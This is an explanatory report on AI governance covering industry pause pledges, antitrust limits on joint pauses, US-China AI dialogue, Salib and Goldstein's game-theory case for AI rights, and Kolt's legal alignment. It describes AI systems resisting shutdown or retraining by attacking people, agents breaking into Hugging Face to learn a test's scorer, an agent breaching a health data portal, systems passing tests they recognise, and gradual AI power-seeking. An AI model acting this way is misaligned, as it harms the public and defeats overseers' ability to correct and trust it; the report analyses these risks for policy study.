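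These decisions show that a company will sometimes give up weeks of work or a product launch for safety. But OpenAI and Anthropic were reacting to failures that had already happened in their own systems, and nobody outside the companies had the power to decide when they could resume. The company in the Friday case has had no such failure and doesn't believe the warning.

AI companies' advance promises have not lasted well. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first, as quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). OpenAI would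 decide whether a rival met that description.

Over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI development. This is a more modest request than an immediate halt. In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for outside evaluators working inside companies, coordination across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Unlike coordination across the industry, admitting evaluators does not require competitors to agree.

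On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though a company that falsely claimed to follow it might face a deception case. Internal controls and audits also don't by themselves slow AI development.

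### When rivals agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could fall into this group, because rivals would be promising each other not to develop or sell products.

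The legal risk depends on how developers design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and that other developers stop work on similar models until someone fixes the problem. If each company decides for itself after hearing the result, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but no company can count on the others to stop. If they sign a contract with inspections and penalties, each can trust the others more, but a prosecutor can use the contract as proof of an illegal agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be somewhat safer legally, though one company's failed test would still restrict another's output.

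Showing that the pause was meant to save lives might not be enough to defend it under antitrust law. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition led to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the idea that competition itself could be dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risk, but a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general could sue even if federal officials approved of the pause.

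The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the worry by announcing that they will weigh good-faith safety cooperation instead of condemning it automatically, an idea discussed in Lawfare. But the announcement would not bind states or private plaintiffs.

Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the president can approve a voluntary agreement among companies for national defence, which gives those that follow it a defence against civil and criminal antitrust suits. The Institute for Law & AI thinks such an agreement could cover a pause, or a limit on how fast training runs grow. In June 2026 Trump used the section to let munitions makers cooperate, after about nine months of preparation, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. AI companies could prepare an agreement now and activate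 it in an emergency, but they could not get a new one ready within days.

The best solution would be a law requiring companies to stop when a model crosses a danger threshold. Companies that obey a statute are not conspiring, and the law would also bind developers that refused to sign an agreement.

### If the United States stops and others don't

An American order does not bind developers in China. AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies are four to eight months behind American ones, but would need about a year to catch up if the American companies stopped, because they learn so much from American models and research. On that estimate, a national halt could last up to a year before the United States lost its lead. The group favours slowing down, so sceptical readers may want to compare its estimate with others. China could also catch up sooner if its own research is stronger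 than the group believes.

Racing doesn't guarantee a lead either. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so China might steal a superhuman system soon after an American company built it. A halt that gave companies time to improve their security could leave the United States further ahead than racing would.

A halt also delays AI's benefits, which hardly matters for two weeks but could lead to many preventable deaths over ten years. Unused chips pile up during a long halt. If the agreement to halt then collapsed, companies could use them all at once and make very fast progress, leaving little time for safety work.

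A treaty could make a halt last longer, but its members would have to agree on what to ban, how to check compliance, and what to do about a country that cheats. In November 2025, MIRI published a draft agreement to be led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require members to track AI chips and check how they are used. That limit is a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. It would have ruled out DeepSeek's base model, which took about three times as many operations as the draft would allow. Such a low limit leaves a margin for improvements in training methods, but it would also stop many companies that are far from the frontier.

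The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, since better methods could make the limit on computing power useless. This ban would be the hardest part to enforce, because a few people can do research in an ordinary office. An American court might also rule that banning the publication of such research violates free speech.

Large data centres would be easier to inspect. AI Futures Project suggests monitoring their network connections to show whether chips are serving customers or training a new model, but engineers still have to develop equipment that a government couldn't fool. Inspectors would also have to find "dark compute", meaning unmonitored chips outside the agreement.

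Punishing a country that cheats may be the hardest problem. Sanctions could take months to work, and an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", a version of nuclear deterrence in which countries would put their chips at risk instead of their cities. A country close to superintelligence might still decide to risk cheating.

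The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that it is already too late for a treaty on AI hacking tools, because anyone can download open models and no sensible leader would give up advanced cyber defences. This is a good argument against such a treaty, but a weaker one against limiting very large training runs, because only a few companies can afford them and the data centres are hard to hide.

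### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Trump and Xi Jinping decided in May 2026 to start an official dialogue. At their summit in September, they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. China supports the dialogue but wants the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

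In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had established the dialogue with China and the two countries were setting up the warning channel. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Nothing he announced would limit what either country may build.

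The channel will work only if each government learns of incidents itself. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both countries first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and must then agree on which ones to pass on. The United States has no such federal rule, and even California's law arguably didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face. Triolo thinks an agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely reason for a warning. Australia says an OpenAI agent has already breached a government health data portal there.

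Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that current relations between the two countries allow. If the system due on Friday were in Shanghai instead of California, American officials could use the channel to describe the danger and ask for a halt, but only the Chinese government could order one.

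## Whether law can govern AI systems directly

Fines, damages and prison deter people and companies who have something to lose. An AI agent that no person directs has no money for a court to take, and nobody can put it in prison. A court could order its developer to delete it, but that threat wouldn't deter an agent that already expects to be deleted. Some scholars therefore propose giving AI systems something to lose, while others propose building them to obey the law even when nobody could punish them.

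### The conflict game

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein consider AI systems whose goals differ from their owners' and that can predict how people will react to them. People can't reliably switch off these moderately powerful systems, but the systems would run a serious risk by fighting. The argument concerns only the systems' behaviour, so it doesn't matter whether they are conscious.

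The argument treats people and AI as two players in a game, each of whom can attack or ignore the other. People attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it, and the AI attacks by permanently preventing people from pursuing their own goals. Each player's payoff is how well it does by its own standards.

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
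| **AI ignores** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do people. They therefore fight and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

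Salib and Goldstein think existing law pushes both sides towards this result. An AI system is its developer's property, so the company can legally delete or retrain it, and the police and courts will help. A company gains by replacing a system that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. But if the old system resists, the harm may fall on everyone, not just the company, so the company has too little reason to be careful.

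The payoffs could be in a different order. If peace were worth 6,000 to each side, neither would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. Salib and Goldstein accept that another game might fit, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. That difficulty makes it a good test of a remedy, but it isn't evidence that people and AI would face these payoffs.

### Two remedies that fail

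In this game, imposing legal duties on AI systems and punishing violations would not deter them from causing harm. People already plan to shut the AI down or take control of it, so the threat of a fine gives it no further reason to comply.

The second remedy is to give AI systems a right not to be deleted, much as laws against cruelty protect animals. Their owners could still make them work, but would have to treat them a little better. Suppose that, with this right, an AI that obeys gets a payoff of 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI prefers this to fighting, which would give it 1,000, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. The result is peaceful, though the AI works mostly for its owner.

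This peace is fragile. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would have only 3,999 to divide when the AI obeyed. The AI would need more than 1,000 to keep it from fighting, and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement, so 3,999 would not be enough for both. People also lose something with every concession, so they have a reason to withdraw the right once they can do so safely. An AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first.

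The two sides couldn't solve the problem by signing a peace treaty either, because if the AI broke the treaty and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

### Adding trade to the game

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems three rights that companies already have. With the right to make contracts, an AI could sell a vaccine design in exchange for computing time. It would also need property rights to keep what it earns, and the right to sue in tort so that a customer can't get the design by threatening to damage the AI.

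Suppose a completed trade is worth 3 to each side and no trade is worth 1. Without an enforceable contract, someone who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and leaves the other side with nothing, so neither side trades. If a court can award damages, cheating is worth only 2, so both sides keep their promises.

Each trade gains a side 3, while a successful attack gains it 5,000. But the two sides can trade repeatedly, and an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it would have gained from an attack.

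| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI trades** | AI 0, people 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

Trading is now the best choice for a side that expects the other to trade. But a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking, because it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Peace therefore depends on how much each side trusts the other. If trade is worth T in total, trading is the better choice only when the chance that the other side attacks at the start is below (T − 5,000) ÷ (T − 4,000).

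| Number of trades | Value of trade to each side | Highest tolerable chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 1,700 | 5,100 | 9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | 88% |

Even slight mistrust would start a war if there were 1,667 trades, but peace would survive a great deal of suspicion if there were 4,000. Salib and Goldstein are fairly optimistic because they expect the gains from trade to be enormous. They would also grant the rights early, before AI systems can threaten anyone, as a sign that people intend to trade. The sign would be more believable at that stage because people would be giving up the option of simply controlling such weak systems.

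The calculation treats a trade in ten years as worth the same as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean more trades were needed. That is true only if the players are patient. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even endless trade is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, which is less than the value of an attack. For trade to be worth more than 5,000, the loss must be below 0.06% per trade, or about 20% a year with one trade a day. The same limit applies to the chance that the relationship ends for another reason, such as the developer closing.

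Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the number of trades must also have no known limit. If the two sides knew when trading would end, they would have little future trade left to protect as the end approached.

### Whether AI systems would want to trade

The examples in *AI Rights for Human Safety* suit a patient AI that can always use more resources. One is a system whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. Primes never run out, so the system always has a use for more computing time.

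Trade probably would not have restrained the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Most of them were trying to learn how a test's scorer worked, and OpenAI could not have sold them that information without ruining the test. Nothing suggests that they cared about income in later years, and an agent that cares only about finishing its current task has no reason to protect future trade. Trade would also fail with an AI whose goal was to rule people, because people would not sell it that power.

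The model also treats AI as a single player and doesn't explain how the law should tell one AI system from another. If one of the hundreds of agents in the July attack had signed a contract and broken it, a court would have needed to know whose money to take. An AI system could also make risky promises through a copy of itself that owned nothing, which would recreate the judgment-proof problem.

### Whether neither side can win cheaply

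In an example from Salib and Goldstein, war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side therefore expects to end up with 40%, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%.

A stronger AI could demand a much larger share. If it had a 95% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1% of resources, it would expect to get about 94% of the resources by fighting. A peaceful division could then leave people with no more than about 6%, before counting any gains from trade. So even if rights prevented a war, they might still leave people poor.

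If an AI could win a war against people while losing almost nothing, and needed nothing from them, no bargain would deter it from attacking. Salib and Goldstein accept this, but think only an extraordinarily powerful AI could win with little risk and before people had time to destroy the resources it wanted. They suggest giving AI more to lose from war, perhaps with a global off switch, which would deter an attack even if it worked only some of the time. They also propose a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an AI takeover. It could go off by accident, but they think losing those chips would hurt people much less than AI.

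### Whether people keep something worth buying

Once people have sold their land and materials to AI systems, they will need to sell their work. Salib and Goldstein argue that even an AI that was better than people at everything might buy it. They give the example of a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could fill in her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it. Economists say the accountant has a comparative advantage. In the same way, an AI might pay people to maintain its computers so that it could use all its computing power to look for primes.

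An AI can copy itself, so its time isn't scarce in the way the lawyer's is. Whether it has reason to trade with people depends on which resource it lacks. If it is short of chips, it can hire people, because people don't need advanced chips to live. If it is short of energy, people compete with it, because growing food and heating homes use energy that the AI could put to better use. Salib and Goldstein admit that such an AI would have a reason to seize the energy and let people starve. Data centres already need a lot of electricity, so this is a serious weakness in the argument.

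Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. If a robot could do a technician's work for $2 a day, no AI would pay the technician more than $2, even if he needed more than that to eat.

### Whether the promises would hold

A court could enforce the sale of a vaccine, but nothing would stop a legislature from repealing the AI's right to sell it. Salib and Goldstein think people would leave such rights in place because they would gain so much from trade. They also reassure readers that if an AI did something terrifying, people would quickly unite to take the rights away. These two points are in tension, because rights that are easy to withdraw are safer for people but give an AI less reason to rely on them.

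Developers would probably oppose the rights as well, because a company that spent billions of dollars on a system would have to bargain with it for work the company can now demand.

Evidence from human societies gives the argument some support. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment, researchers gave randomly chosen Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares, and those people became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. People also have roughly equal abilities and can't copy themselves, so it is unclear how much of this evidence applies to AI.

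### How rights could increase the danger

The published version of *AI Rights for Human Safety* says that the rights "are not a panacea" and that catastrophic conflict could still happen in many ways. An AI could spend its earnings on weapons, political influence or research that makes it more capable. It might trade peacefully for years and attack once it was strong enough to win.

Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights, a moderately powerful AI would attack almost immediately, so at worst rights only delay the conflict. This reply depends on the prisoner's dilemma being an accurate model of the situation. Suppose instead that the chance of conflict without rights is only 5%, and that people would lose half of such conflicts. The chance of disaster is then 2.5%. If rights cut the chance of conflict to 3% but made AI strong enough to win 95% of conflicts, the chance of disaster would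 rise to 2.85%.

To prevent this, the law could attach duties to the rights. An AI might have to get human approval before improving itself, keep records of how it uses computing power, and stay out of politics and the arms trade. Because the rights would give it something to lose, a court could punish a breach by taking its money or barring it from certain business. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty on how much closer the breach brought the AI to being uncontrollable, since the breach might not have harmed anyone yet. They would not give AI systems rights to reproduce, improve themselves or keep secrets.

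They also say that banning the development of such dangerous systems might be wise, if it were feasible. Their proposal is meant for a world where people build them anyway. The proposal makes most sense for a patient AI that is hard to control but still needs people. If developers can keep AI systems under control, giving them rights would mainly make the systems richer.

### Building AI systems that obey the law

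*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys a different approach, which is to design AI systems to act lawfully. AI companies now write most of the principles that their models learn, with little say from the public. In a democracy, laws come from legislatures and courts that answer to the public, at least in principle, and laws cover far more situations than a company's document does.

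Kolt and colleagues describe three uses of law: training a system to follow legal rules, teaching it lawyers' methods for applying a vague rule to a new case, and borrowing legal structures that help people trust each other and cooperate.

One way to apply legal rules to an AI system is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would break the law. A system that follows this approach would not lie in an advertisement, even if no advertising law applied to software. Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors call their version "law-following AI". Salib and Goldstein describe it as a proposal that developers train AI agents to be internally motivated to obey the law. O'Keefe and his co-authors would also consider changing the law to give the agents legal duties.

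The agent also has to identify which country's law applies. Its developer might be in California, its server in Ireland, its user in Brazil and the person it affects in Japan. Kolt and colleagues suggest giving agents up-to-date legal databases for each country and testing whether they choose the right country's law. Lawyers often disagree about this, so some mistakes are inevitable.

### Knowing the law and following it

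An AI system can accurately predict what a court would decide without that prediction affecting what it does. Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* draws on two legal thinkers to explain the difference between predicting the law and being guided by it. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only because of what will happen to him if he breaks it. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart described people who take an "internal point of view" and use legal rules as a standard for judging their own conduct.

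Suppose a false advertisement would earn $1 million, the fine is $5 million, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected fine is only $500,000, so an AI that reasons like Holmes's bad man will publish the advertisement, while one with Hart's attitude will reject it without doing the calculation. This difference in attitude matters more as systems get better at hiding what they do. If the chance of getting caught fell to 1%, the fine would have to exceed $100 million to deter the first AI.

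Teaching an AI more law doesn't make it reliably disposed to follow the law. At least one of the July agents knew that its attack was arguably unauthorised but wasn't reliably disposed to hold back.

Researchers can test whether agents commit fraud or insider trading, and Kolt reports that telling an agent to obey the law sometimes improves its behaviour. But a system that recognises a test could get a perfect score and still break the law outside the test. Developers could use other AI systems to inspect agents, though those systems might have the same fault.

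A stronger instruction might help a little. Dario Amodei said in February 2026 that developers could in principle be required to begin every model's constitution, the document that guides its behaviour, with a common section that overrides the rest. Kolt suggests that this section could be about obeying the law. When he wrote, obeying the law was not among the absolute limits in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. But the section would work only if training made the model act on it.

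The main limit of legal alignment is that it gives developers a better goal but not a more reliable way to achieve it. A developer who could reliably make a powerful AI obey the law could probably make it follow other instructions too, and would already have solved much of the misalignment problem.

### A harmful act that no law forbids

Suppose an AI agent buys natural gas for a company that generates electricity for its own data centres. During a very cold week in January 2028, the agent calculates that it can profit by outbidding the region's power stations. It also predicts that the resulting power cuts will kill several hundred people. Assume that each purchase is legal and no emergency rule reserves gas for heating.

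An agent that only follows legal rules would buy the gas. The duty to take reasonable care covers many harms that no legislature foresaw, but a court would be unlikely to find a company negligent just for offering a higher price. The problem is harder if a thousand agents each buy a tenth of a percent of the gas, because no single purchase causes the power cuts. Kolt warns about this kind of harm, in which very large numbers of AI agents make quick decisions that are harmless individually but destructive together.

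An agent trained in legal interpretation might do better. It could consider the purpose of the region's energy laws, conclude that they exist partly to keep people warm, and leave the gas alone. But it would be refusing a lawful and profitable deal because of its own view of what the law is for, and another agent might interpret the same laws differently. Kolt and colleagues say that current systems can't yet make the moral judgements that this kind of interpretation requires. They call legal alignment a "lower bound", to be used alongside other safety methods and regulation of the companies.

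The gap is smaller for the catastrophes that people fear most. Murder, hacking and the release of a deadly pathogen are already crimes almost everywhere, so an AI that reliably obeyed the law would not commit them. But an AI could gain power slowly and lawfully by advising ministers, managing investments and running companies until people depended on it too much to replace it.

### AI systems that write and enforce the law

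Both approaches assume that people make the rules. Kolt expects AI systems to have three roles in the legal system. They will be subjects of law in practice, because their actions will either comply with the law or break it. They will use the law, for instance by negotiating licences and contracts for a company. (They can't currently sue in their own name, but websites already let AI agents hire people to do things for them.) They will also help to make and enforce the law.

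AI systems have already begun to fill that third role. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a water meter law that ChatGPT had written. The US Department of Transportation has reportedly planned to draft regulations with AI, and some federal judges have used AI for research and to help write opinions. Anthropic credits several Claude models as contributors to the constitution that guides Claude, and says they wrote first drafts of some passages.

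An AI that drafts the rules for AI has a conflict of interest. In one of Kolt's examples, it writes lenient rules on cryptocurrency so that AI agents can trade more freely. Harm could also happen without a selfish goal, because most legal AI systems will probably depend on a few underlying models. Suppose a legislature, a regulator and a court each use an AI that misses 10% of serious errors. If the errors they miss are unrelated, 0.1% of serious errors will get past all three, but if they all use the same model, as many as 10% could.

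People could also become unable to understand or obey the law. AI systems might change rules faster than anyone could learn them, or write judgments that only other AI systems could follow. They might require a driver or doctor to guard against more risks than a human can keep in mind. If they also enforced the rules, they could detect every small offence. This would catch more tax cheats but make civil disobedience almost impossible. Someone who wanted to challenge an unjust law might be punished before a court heard the case.

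Kolt calls the danger "legal disempowerment", and thinks giving AI systems legal rights could make it worse. Companies used their legal rights to become powerful enough to shape the law, sometimes against the public interest, and AI systems could do the same. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems to buy political influence, but that rule would be much weaker if AI systems drafted its exceptions and decided when to enforce it.

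Legislatures could keep more control by treating laws about AI differently from other laws. People could write these laws, keep them short enough for every legislator to read, and leave cases under them to human judges. Officials who needed AI to check a draft could use models from several developers. This would be slower, and a country that feared falling behind its rivals might not do it. Kolt expects people and AI to end up shaping the law together. People would still have the final word only if they could understand a law well enough to reject it, and if those who had enforced it would obey the law that replaced it.
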